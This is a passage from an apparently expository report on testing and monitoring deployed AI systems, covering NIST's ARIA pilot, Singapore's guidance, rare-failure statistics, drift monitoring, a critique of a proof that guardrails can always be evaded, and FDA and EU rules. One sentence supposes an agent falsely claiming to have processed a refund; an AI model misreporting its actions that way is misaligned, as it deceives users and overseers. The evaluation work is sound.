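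The five model-test items for the travel application scored 0, 0, 3.00 (for broken rules), 0 and 0.62, which average 0.72. The other scores NIST (2025) published for this application combine as follows.

| Testing level | Annotators | Users | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | Not asked | 0.72 |
| Red teaming | 3.52 | 2.24 | 2.88 |
| Field testing | 3.06 | 1.67 | 2.36 |

The headline is 2.88, from red teaming. In the two other examples that NIST published, it comes from a different level each time.

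| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications, since each had a different model and task. The pilot scores also don't account for measurement uncertainty. The table therefore shows which kind of test went worst for each application, but not that the travel application is safer than the meal planner.

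### What lies behind the headlines

The TV application's overall score of 4.29 is the average of 3.58 from annotators and 5.00 from field testers. The testers rated how unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying it was at 5.00, which corresponds to 4, the midpoint of the questionnaire's seven-point scale, if NIST spread the ratings evenly from 0 to 10. On whether it had revealed spoilers, they gave it 0.0, the best possible score. The testers therefore raised the overall score because they were lukewarm about the application, not because it failed at its task of withholding spoilers.

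That is reasonable for an index of validity, because a chatbot that people find unhelpful isn't serving its purpose. But a buyer worried about leaks needs the scores further down the tree. Annotators scored the TV application's rule-breaking at 5.00 in model testing, 5.40 in red teaming and 3.26 in field testing. The field-testing score is well above the users' 0.0, perhaps because annotators also counted permitted information that the chatbot withheld. Viewers who haven't finished a series may also not recognise a spoiler.

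The choice of average matters here too. If NIST had used the mean of the field testers' five item scores instead of the median, their score would have been 3.33 rather than 5.00, and the field-test score would have been 3.46. The headline score would then have been 3.55, from red teaming. The three levels of testing also include different questions, and only five annotator items appear at all three. On those five, the TV application averages 2.29 in model testing, 3.74 in red teaming and 2.88 in field testing.

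The meal planner did worst on the script, where annotators gave it 9.00 for not operating as claimed and 7.00 for not addressing the request. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that field testers may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the model may struggle with single automated prompts, or that the script may not resemble how people plan meals. The script partly supports the last two explanations. Several of its eight prompts read like replies, such as one beginning "Actually, this is what I meant", and would be confusing without the earlier conversation. Another is a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". Greenberg and colleagues also note that the high scores come from small samples.

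Using the highest of the three level scores is a sensible precaution, because a good result on the script then can't offset a bad one with users. But random error in the estimates also tends to raise the highest score. If an application's true score were 3 at every level and each estimate had a standard error of 1, the highest of the three would average about 3.8.

At lower levels of the tree, the index can understate serious failures. Suppose 20 people with nut allergies try a meal planner and one gets a recipe containing peanuts. If the other 19 report no problem, the median is 0. The mean would be at most 0.5, which also looks harmless.

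GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* quotes NIST's Mark Przybocki as saying that a single number is often insufficient for systems this complex. The tree is useful because readers can see where its overall score came from. Listing serious failures beside that score would compensate for the averaging, which can hide them.

### Annotators, small samples and short conversations

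Even trained annotators find it hard to decide whether a chatbot has broken a rule. NIST's *ARIA Annotation* describes a process of training, labelling, feedback and calibration (getting annotators to apply labels the same way), followed by a quality check. The report gives separate counts for labels with and without calibration.

| Did the application break a rule? | Non-calibrated labels | Calibrated labels |
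|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | None listed |
| No determination, because of an earlier answer | 223 | None listed |

Among the definite answers, 29% of the non-calibrated labels were "yes", compared with 18% of the calibrated ones. The two sets of labels may cover different dialogues, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of calibration, but it is large enough that anyone using the scores should check which labels they are based on. The counts also don't show how often annotators agreed about the same dialogue. Even good agreement wouldn't prove the labels correct, because annotators can all learn the same mistake during calibration.

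The scores for low-value information look especially doubtful. Annotators gave the three applications 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and gave all three 4.69 in red teaming. Three chatbots with different models and tasks are unlikely to be so similar, so the scores probably reflect how the annotators or the scoring worked. Only two annotators handled this category, and they made 65 annotations between them.

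For the three published examples, Greenberg and colleagues collected opinions from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. Even if all 19 field testers used the same application without a serious failure, as many as 15% of users could still have one. The pilot is too small to support a decision about releasing any of the applications, but it was meant to develop methods.

The field tests also didn't fully reproduce real use. Participants were asked to imagine that they wanted to plan a meal or a trip. Afterwards they rated how likely they were to cook the meal or travel, but they didn't have to act on their plans. Under the pilot's rules, an application could adapt to the user during a session but had to be resettable to the same starting state. Schwartz and colleagues left the study of how users change over longer periods to future evaluations. The pilot therefore couldn't show whether people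 stop checking a travel assistant's answers after it has been right ten times.

### NIST's planned improvements

In the pilot, NIST waited until testing had finished to decide which questions and labels counted towards validity. Even honest researchers could then choose items because of how the results turned out. NIST now plans to make this choice while it designs the questions, so that the annotators' items match the users'. It is also considering weighting the items, so that breaking an allergy rule could count for more than giving a long-winded recipe.

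NIST also wants to carry uncertainty through the tree. One method Greenberg and colleagues are considering is bootstrapping, in which an analyst draws a new sample from the existing sessions, repeating some and omitting others, and recomputes the whole tree. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the headline scores shows how much the score depends on which sessions were in the test. The analyst should resample people rather than single answers, because one person's answers tend to be similar. Bootstrapping can't compensate for leaving people out of the test, such as users who speak little English.

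Comparing two applications would still require them to do the same task under the same scoring. Greenberg and colleagues define one tree as no riskier than another only if

F₁(k) ≤ F₂(k) for every point k in the tree

where F₁(k) and F₂(k) are the two applications' scores at that point. If one travel chatbot does better in red teaming and the other does better with ordinary users, neither ranks above the other. This is inconvenient for a buyer who wants a league table, but it prevents the headline from hiding a trade-off that the buyer ought to consider.

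On 18 September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which explains how to plan an ARIA-style evaluation and sets out its components. The pilot report, by contrast, describes what NIST did with seven applications. A hospital could use the approach to evaluate its discharge assistant, but it would have to supply its own scenarios, patients and annotators. The harder test of the manual will be whether two teams using it reach similar conclusions about the same assistant.

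### Singapore's approach to deployed systems

The Global AI Assurance Pilot started with AI that organisations were using for their own purposes, and paired those organisations with testers. The organisation knows its customers and which mistakes are serious, while the testers know how to provoke and measure failures. The organisation doesn't need a proxy for its main risk, because its system is already exposed to that risk in use.

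After the pilot, Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI) published guidance, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026). It cites the pilot and a related sandbox as practical demonstrations of its principles. It doesn't report how often the tested systems failed or whether testing made them safer, so the evidence for its advice is mostly practical experience.

The guidance explains how a risk changes when a model becomes part of a product. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot with the same weakness might invent a refund policy. An agent with access to payments might process the wrong refund or falsely claim to have processed one.

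Testers should therefore use the system as its users do, with the same filters, tools and memory. For the airline, this means a copy of the fare database and a refund tool that behaves like the real one, including when it returns an error or is unavailable. This test setup has to be isolated so that a test doesn't send anyone money. Singapore AISI recommends measuring both the outcome and the steps that led to it. The airline could check whether the right refund reached the test account, whether the assistant used the right tool and whether what it told the passenger was true.

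Good test data are hard to produce. The guidance suggests starting with a small, high-quality set of cases, expanding it with variations, and checking the result with experts and against records of real use. But if the airline's original cases contain no group bookings, the variations may not contain any either. Automated marking is another weak point. Singapore AISI considers human evaluation the most reliable option but recognises that it doesn't scale easily. It suggests fixed rules for objective criteria, such as the amount of a refund, and model judges for more subjective ones.

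Testers can set a pass mark by combining two kinds of threshold. Some failures are unacceptable whatever the average, so the developers must fix any that appear and the testers must test again. This would catch the single peanut recipe that a median hides, although 500 test conversations without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 0.6%. For everything else, testers can compare the system with its previous version, similar systems or people doing the same job.

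### Realism against reproducibility

Singapore AISI acknowledges that results from such tests are hard to compare across deployments. If a bank's assistant passes 96% of its tests and a hospital's passes 91%, the difference may only be due to the hospital's harder cases or stricter markers. Confidentiality can make comparison harder still, because an organisation may not let testers publish the cases that would explain the difference.

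The two approaches treat a chatbot's memory in opposite ways. ARIA requires each application to return to the same starting state, so one tester's session doesn't affect the next. Singapore AISI recommends reproducing any memory that could influence the system, including its history with a user. ARIA's rule makes tests easier to repeat, but testers would miss it if an airline assistant became more generous with a passenger who had complained five times before.

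NIST's design falls between a benchmark and a trial with a working product. In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) describe its setting as "controlled real-world conditions". They argue that shared tasks, data and metrics reduce costs and make results reproducible. They also recognise that contextual information is slow to collect, and that automating the work can remove details without anyone noticing. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation is closer to a benchmark. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that it grades models on exclusive data.

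The meal planner shows why repeatability isn't enough. If the script is flawed, another team could run the same eight prompts, get a score near 6.30 again and still learn little about how the chatbot treats people planning dinner.

Realistic tests can be reproducible in a different sense. Two teams that recruit similar people and follow the same procedure should get similar averages, even though no two field testers will have the same conversation. How close the averages are depends largely on the number of testers. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, two teams with 19 testers each will get averages more than 0.8 points apart about a third of the time by chance alone. With 200 testers each, that difference falls to 0.25 points. Some of the apparent conflict between realism and reproducibility therefore comes from not having enough money for more testers.

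Better records would help with the rest. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Kumar, 2026) proposes describing each evaluation with two structured maps of concepts, one for the subject being tested and one for the testing process. The method keeps human judgement at specific points and lets evaluators trace where a failure occurred. The airline could use the first map to find that nobody had tested group bookings, but only if the map's makers had thought to include them. Another team could use the second map to repeat the procedure with different passengers.

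Singapore AISI calls for shared reporting standards, which an existing international network could work on. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network, whose ten members include Singapore, the United States and the European Union, completed its first best-practice document in July.

The airline can combine the approaches. It could compare candidate assistants by running the same scripted conversations on each, with the memory reset each time. It could then give the best candidate to 200 passengers with real claims and their full history, and have staff check each refund before paying it. Both tests should share some questions and labels, so that a difference in results doesn't come merely from asking different things. If the assistant does well on the script but badly with passengers, the airline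 should delay the release and read the failed conversations rather than average the two scores, which would hide the problem.

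## Checking again after release

If all 200 passengers in the airline's trial get the right refund, the assistant could still get about 1.5% of refunds wrong. A larger trial would lower that figure, but some failures are too rare for any affordable test to find. The airline will only see them once millions of people use the assistant, so it has to keep checking after release.

### Why clean tests miss rare failures

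Suppose the assistant fails in a proportion p of conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others. The chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, which still allows up to 30,000 failures over 100 million uses. To lower that limit to 100 failures, the airline would need three million tests without a failure.

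Even the 30,000 is optimistic, because test conversations are rarely independent. The airline might produce its 10,000 by writing 200 scenarios and having a model reword each one 50 times. If all the wordings of a scenario succeed or fail together, the airline has effectively run only 200 tests, and the bound rises to 1.5 million failures. With a milder correlation of 0.2 between wordings, the tests are equivalent to about 930 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 320,000 failures. If the marker misses half the failures, the bound doubles.

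The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the vendor's next update leaves the failure rate unchanged.

### Logs, samples and privacy

NIST held three workshops on monitoring in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the results into six kinds of monitoring. For the airline, these would cover whether refunds are correct (functionality), whether the refund tool responds (operations), whether staff still check the assistant's work (human factors), whether anyone is trying forged emails (security), whether the assistant follows consumer law (compliance) and whether it changes how people are treated more widely (large-scale impacts). Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, so Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected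 them.

To trace a wrong refund, the airline needs a log of the conversation, the versions of the model, instructions and fare database, every use of a tool, and any correction by staff. It also needs to know what happened later, such as a complaint or a reversed decision. Often no one has all of this information. The vendor sees requests to its model, the airline sees the payment, and neither sees a conversation that an employee pastes into a chatbot on a personal account.

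Since nobody can read 100 million conversations, the airline has to sample them. A random sample is good for estimating how often common failures happen, but if one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, a random sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including one. The airline should also read conversations that are more likely to have gone wrong, such as those that led to complaints or unusually large payments.

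Reviewers have to weight the two samples to estimate an overall rate. Suppose a filter flags 20,000 of a month's million conversations, and reviewers find failures in 100 of 500 flagged conversations and 2 of 500 unflagged ones. The estimate is 4,000 failures among the flagged conversations (20% of 20,000) and 3,920 among the unflagged ones (0.4% of 980,000). The second number is very uncertain, because two failures in a sample of 500 are compatible with anything from about 500 to 14,000 failures among all the unflagged conversations. Extra reviewing time is therefore best spent on the unflagged conversations.

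Reading conversations intrudes on passengers' privacy. Anthropic's monitoring tool Clio reduces the intrusion by having a model summarise each conversation without identifying details, group similar summaries and describe only groups above a minimum size. Analysts can then see that many passengers are asking about a cancelled route without seeing who they are. But if the assistant gives five passengers dangerous advice, their group may be too small to appear. Clio's developers call this a trade-off between privacy and granularity. Removing names doesn't always protect privacy, because the time and details of an incident can identify the person involved.

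### Detecting drift and deciding when to retest

Drift is a change over time in the messages a system receives or in how well it handles them. A simple control chart can detect drift by showing whether a weekly result lies outside the range that chance would normally produce. Suppose reviewers usually find failures in 2% of a weekly sample of 1,000 conversations. Chance alone gives this failure rate a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points, so the airline might investigate whenever the rate exceeds 3.3%, which is three standard deviations above normal.

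If the true rate rises to 3%, the chart has only about a one-in-four chance of triggering an alarm each week, so the airline will take four weeks on average to notice. With 250,000 conversations a week, that delay means 10,000 extra failures. A larger sample would shorten the delay. A cumulative chart would too, because it adds up small excesses from week to week and is better at detecting a modest but lasting change.

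The airline can narrow down the cause by asking the assistant the same questions every night. If its answers get worse, something in the AI system has changed. If they stay as good while real conversations get worse, the passengers or their circumstances have probably changed.

Many changes are known in advance, so it would be careless to wait for their effects to show up on a chart. The hospital could agree on a list of changes that require retesting its discharge assistant.

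| What changes | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor replaces the model | The full set of tests, including the doctors' catch rate |
| Instructions | The hospital asks for shorter text | Whether essential warnings survive, and whether patients understand the text |
| Tools | The assistant gains access to the pharmacy system | The hazard analysis, then permissions and error handling |
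| Users | Nurses start approving drafts | Whether nurses catch planted errors |
| Setting | The hospital opens a children's ward | Doses, vocabulary and conversations with parents |

The vendor may also change a model without announcing it, which is another reason to run the fixed questions every night.

Somebody also has to decide what to do about a bad result. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that the plan for responding to anomalies detected by monitoring was often unclear. The hospital could give the senior doctor on duty the authority to switch off the assistant at any hour, and require that it be switched off if a dangerous error reaches a patient. Staff need regular practice working without it, or switching it off will create a new hazard. The hospital can return to an older version of the model only if the vendor still offers it.

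### Silent trials and staged release

In a silent trial, the system works on live cases but nobody acts on its output. The discharge assistant could draft instructions for every patient for a month while doctors write their own without seeing the drafts. Pharmacists would then compare the two sets of instructions. The assistant would have to handle real records, late laboratory results and software faults, but could not mislead a patient.

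A silent trial in the Thai eye clinics would have shown how many images the software rejected and how slowly they uploaded, but not how nurses and patients reacted to a rejection. The method suits the refund assistant less well, because a passenger's second message depends on the reply to the first. If staff write the replies, the airline can judge the assistant's next answer at any point but cannot see how a whole conversation with it would go. The hospital also has to decide beforehand what to do if a reviewer notices that a silent draft was right and the doctor's instructions were dangerous, because it would be hard to justify waiting until the end of the month to tell the patient.

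In a staged release, the organisation starts with a few users or a narrow use, then expands as evidence builds up. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators certify robots and other physical AI systems in similar stages. A drone might start with permission to fly over countryside in daylight, then gain permission for night flights or towns. Regulators could also withdraw permissions if the drone's performance fell. The paper compares this to how regulators usually approve medicines, first for narrow uses and then for wider ones as evidence of safety grows.

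In the paper's example, testers try a delivery robot in simulation, then at a controlled site where they set up situations in which it is likely to fail, and then on real streets. This order is sensible because the robot can make its worst mistakes where they do the least harm. However, the paper sets out a concept and does not show that robots certified this way have fewer accidents.

The 3/n rule shows how slow a cautious release can be. Suppose the airline expects 100 million conversations a year and gives the assistant 1% of them. Before increasing that share, it wants to be confident that the assistant seriously fails in fewer than one conversation in 100,000. The airline then needs 300,000 conversations with no serious failure, which takes nearly four months, and it has to check every one. Most companies won't wait that long for each update. They could instead limit the damage at each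 stage, for example by capping the refunds the assistant can pay without approval. One stage should also cover a whole country, so that any trick can spread as it would after a full release.

### What usage studies and incident databases report

AI companies have published some measurements of how people use their products. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used automated classifiers on about a million conversations so that no researcher had to read them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, so a test based on office tasks in 2024 would have covered a shrinking share of what people did. By July 2025, users were sending about 18 billion messages a week. At that volume, a failure affecting one message in a million would have happened 18,000 times a week.

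OpenAI also reported in October 2025 that an estimated 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused or worsened any of the crises, and OpenAI acknowledged that small errors could change them significantly.

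Such studies have a denominator, the count of all users or conversations in which a problem could have occurred. But the company chooses what to measure and publish, and outsiders can rarely check the result. Patterns in one company's data also may not hold elsewhere, as Clio's developers caution about their own tool.

Outsiders maintain incident databases and can record failures that a company would prefer not to publicise, but the databases don't measure how much AI is used, so they can't give a failure rate. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, up 56% from 149 the year before. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 100 million to 300 million. If the total number of AI users also tripled, incidents per user fell by almost half. But the database also covers deepfakes and self-driving cars, whose use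 may have grown at a different rate, so these numbers don't show whether AI became safer.

The number of recorded incidents also depends on who reports them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after the airline's chatbot gave wrong advice on claiming a bereavement fare. The case made international news because the passenger brought a claim and won. Another passenger who got the same answer and gave up would not appear in any public record. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who complained that incident monitoring is "so dependent on news coverage", and they note that each database uses its own criteria. More recorded incidents in a year may therefore mean more failures, more users or more press coverage.

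The databases are still useful for finding kinds of failure. One well-documented case is enough reason for the airline to test bereavement fares. The airline needs its own logs to estimate how often its assistant fails. It should not treat a lack of complaints as success, because a passenger whom the assistant wrongly refuses may never learn of the mistake.

### NIST's proof about guardrails

Attackers can search for rare failures, so a low average failure rate gives limited protection against attacks. On 9 June 2026, NIST publicised a mathematical argument by one of its scientists for moving from a "one and done" security model to continuous monitoring and updating. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the guardrails that block unacceptable prompts. The theorem shows that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics.

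The theorem treats prompts as strings of text of unlimited length. A policy bans an infinite set of them, since anyone can lengthen a banned prompt by adding harmless words. A checker C(T, p) returns 1 only if the statement T is true and p is a proof of it that the checker can verify. The theorem states that for any checker there is a true statement T about the banned prompts for which

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

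The proof follows a version of Gödel's argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n bits", where x is a banned prompt. This is true of infinitely many banned prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer.
2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for at least one x. A program could then search through all banned prompts and proofs until it found such a case, and print x.
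3. That program would be short. It needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number for everything else, which is less than n when n is large enough.
4. A program shorter than n bits would then print x, which contradicts the statement that the checker verified.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and extends the result to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt.

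This conclusion goes further than the proof, which shows only that the checker can't verify a statement about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt. A guardrail has to detect whether the prompt is harmful, and it can block a prompt without any information about such programs. A filter that refuses every prompt would be useless, but it would never let a harmful one through. To rule out robust guardrails, the theorem would therefore need a further condition, such as that the system must still answer legitimate questions. If prompt length is limited, a complete list of banned prompts could also exist in principle. Vassilev's practical point is stronger, because there are far too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all.

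The theorem also doesn't establish what share of attacks will succeed, how attackers can find a working prompt, or how often defenders should update their guardrails. It doesn't apply to drift or to honest passengers who get wrong answers. The best reasons to keep updating guardrails are that people can phrase the same request in endless ways and that, in a 2025 study Vassilev cites, attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

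NIST's advice is sound even without the theorem. NIST recommends that red teams constantly look for new attacks, developers update guardrails against what they find, and organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack works. Vassilev aims to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. The airline can both raise that cost and reduce what an attacker stands to gain. Someone who might spend £5,000 looking for a trick worth £50,000 has no reason to if the airline caps automatic refunds at £300 and blocks the trick after its first few uses.

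### US and EU rules on repeated checks

Regulators that are used to approving finished products have to decide how to handle later changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers ask for approval of future changes in advance. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended modifications and how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and should assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device. If it approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

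The maker of an eye-screening system might plan to retrain it on darker photographs. The plan could require a test on 5,000 new images from dim clinics and forbid the update if the retrained system detects less disease than the current one. Like preregistering a trial, setting the pass mark in advance prevents anyone from choosing it to fit the result. Teaching the system to detect a different disease would probably fall outside the plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new submission.

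The guidance has been final since August 2025, but a plan is optional. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's standard statement that guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities. The plan also centres on changes the manufacturer makes. If a clinic buys worse cameras, the software's accuracy may fall even though nobody has modified it.

The EU AI Act covers that case better, at least on paper. Its *Chapter IX Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance* requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. But the provider may have no way of learning about the cameras unless the clinics report them.

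Providers must also report serious incidents under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Providers should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version before they repair it. The European Commission has drafted guidance and a reporting template, and seeks to align them with the OECD's incident monitor. Common criteria would make reports easier to compare, but would not provide the denominators needed to calculate incident rates.

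The EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets stricter conditions for tests before a system goes on sale. A national authority has to approve the plan, but if it doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved where national law allows it. The test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent and can leave at any time, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

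| Rule | What prompts a check | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | A planned change to the device | Validate the change by the method the FDA has reviewed |
| EU real-world testing | A provider wants to try a system before sale | Approved plan, consent and reversible decisions |
| EU post-market monitoring | None needed, since monitoring is continuous | Collect and analyse performance data |
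| EU incident reporting | A serious incident | Report within 15, ten or two days, then investigate |

The EU AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 covers its articles on testing, monitoring and incidents, but these concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the classification rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also replaced a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans with guidance that includes a voluntary template. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to the listed uses.

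High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though providers and public authorities must bring systems intended for public authorities into compliance by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives providers of old systems a reason to avoid major improvements or to describe them as minor. The FDA's plans, by contrast, make improvements easier if the manufacturer has thought them through in advance. Similarly, the EU does not require a new assessment for changes to a system that keeps learning if the provider set out those changes in the original assessment.

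European authorities can order a system off the market. The same 2026 regulation makes the EU's AI Office responsible for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities remain responsible for most others, including medical devices. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a suspected infringement, the Office has up to four months to announce whether it will. A hospital that finds a dangerous fault should switch the system off itself rather than wait for the authorities to act.

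### The objection that users become test subjects

Some critics say that monitoring after release turns the public into test subjects without their consent, and they have a point. If the airline skips a test with planted errors because it expects passengers to find the real ones, it saves money by passing the risk to people who gain nothing from taking it.

The EU AI Act requires a provider to get informed consent to try a high-risk system on 200 people in real-world conditions before sale. It does not require the same consent for monitoring the millions who may use the system afterwards, although data protection law still applies. *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists what the provider must explain before a test, including its purpose and any inconvenience it may cause.

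Without monitoring, those millions of passengers would face the same failures, and the airline would take longer to notice and fix them. Asking everyone for consent could also leave problems out of the data, because the people who refuse may be the ones the system treats worst. Counting errors in existing records is easier to defend than deliberately testing a riskier version on some passengers, which should require consent.

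Since the 3/n rule means that someone will be the first to meet a rare failure, the airline can at least limit the harm. Before release, it can run every test it can afford. It can tell passengers that they are talking to an AI system and how it uses their conversations, and let them talk to a person instead without waiting longer. If it finds a fault, it can search its logs for everyone affected and pay them what it owes, including those who never complained. The hospital has to be more cautious, because it may not be able to undo the effect of a wrong dose even if it corrects the patient's instructions.

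## Measuring effects on skills, institutions and society

A hospital's logs could show that every set of discharge instructions its AI assistant wrote was correct, even while its doctors were losing the ability to write them. The hospital might not notice until the assistant went down for a day. Other effects don't show up in any single user's records. For example, if every job applicant has an AI tool that writes good cover letters, employers may stop paying attention to them.

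Effects on skills, institutions and society, which Schwartz and colleagues call second-order effects, can take months or years to appear. By then much else has changed too, so it is hard to work out how much of the change the AI system caused.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so clinics track the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a 2025 study of four Polish centres by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. The centres introduced such software in late 2021 and from then on used it on some dates but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those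 done without it in the three months after.

Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a large change.

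The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Zhou points out that the two groups of patients differed. The later group included more men, but that should have raised detection, because doctors find adenomas more often in men. Adjusted for patients' characteristics, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the software arrived.

Workload is a more serious rival explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once those with AI are included. Busier doctors may have hurried or been tired. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which would help show whether they hurried. Osmani also doubts that doctors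 with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. If so, a reminder might be enough to restore their performance.

Budzyń and colleagues call their own work hypothesis-generating in a reply to several letters, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They also point out that skill loss could distort trials of the software. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before AI is introduced, and afterwards in 30% with it and 22% without it. A trial that starts after the rollout would measure an eight-point gain from the software, although the detection rate is only two points higher than before the rollout.

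### Separating the system's effect from everything else

The Polish study had no comparison group of clinics that never got the software. With one, researchers could have used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (after − before, with the AI system) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose similar clinics without AI had seen their detection rate fall from 27.0% to 24.0% over the same winter. The estimated effect of the software would then be (22.4 − 28.4) − (24.0 − 27.0) = −3.0 points, half the original figure. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had adopted AI, though they don't need to start at the same level. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the two groups' detection rates changed by similar amounts in earlier years. The assumption fails if, for example, clinics bought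 the software because their detection rates were already falling.

A staggered rollout, like the hospital's phased release to its wards in random order, provides several such comparisons. They rely on staff not changing their behaviour before their turn comes or carrying new habits from one ward to another. Analysts should also compare each ward that has started with one that is still waiting for the discharge assistant. Suppose the assistant lowers doctors' unaided scores by two points in their first year of using it and by four more in their second. If Ward A started a year before Ward B, an analyst who uses A as the comparison for B's first year gets −2 − (−4) = +2, and the assistant seems to have raised the scores of B's doctors.

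To measure slower effects, the hospital could test the same panel of doctors every year without the assistant. This would show whose skills change, which separate yearly samples can't do. But the results represent the whole group only if the doctors who drop out have changed in the same way as those who stay. Suppose 200 doctors each catch 90% of planted errors at the start. Five years later, 150 still do, but 50 have fallen to 60%, so the true average is 82.5%. If 40 of those 50 have left the panel, the remaining doctors average 88.1%, and most of the decline is missing from the results. The yearly test could also keep panel members in practice, so their results would miss a decline among colleagues who never take it.

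None of these methods shows why a change happened. In qualitative fieldwork, a researcher spends weeks on the ward watching and interviewing people, as Google's team did in the Thai eye clinics. At the Polish centres, a fieldworker might have seen whether doctors rushed through a fuller schedule or waited for the software's markings. Fieldwork depends on people behaving much as usual while watched, and on the places visited resembling the others in the ways that matter. It helps researchers decide what to measure, but a few weeks on two wards can't show how common a habit is across a country.

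### Later evidence on doctors' skills

Two other studies followed doctors for longer than the Polish one and found no overall loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 Norwegian doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a three-year, single-centre study by Okumura and colleagues.

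| | Poland | Norway | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 1,443 | 5,013 | Over 4,700 |
| When doctors worked without AI | On some days, while using it on others | After the researchers had removed it | In some examinations, while using it in others |
| What doctors had to find | An adenoma | A growth of at least 5 mm | An adenoma |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%; inexperienced: 31.9% to 36.3% | No decline, and gains among doctors who already found the most |

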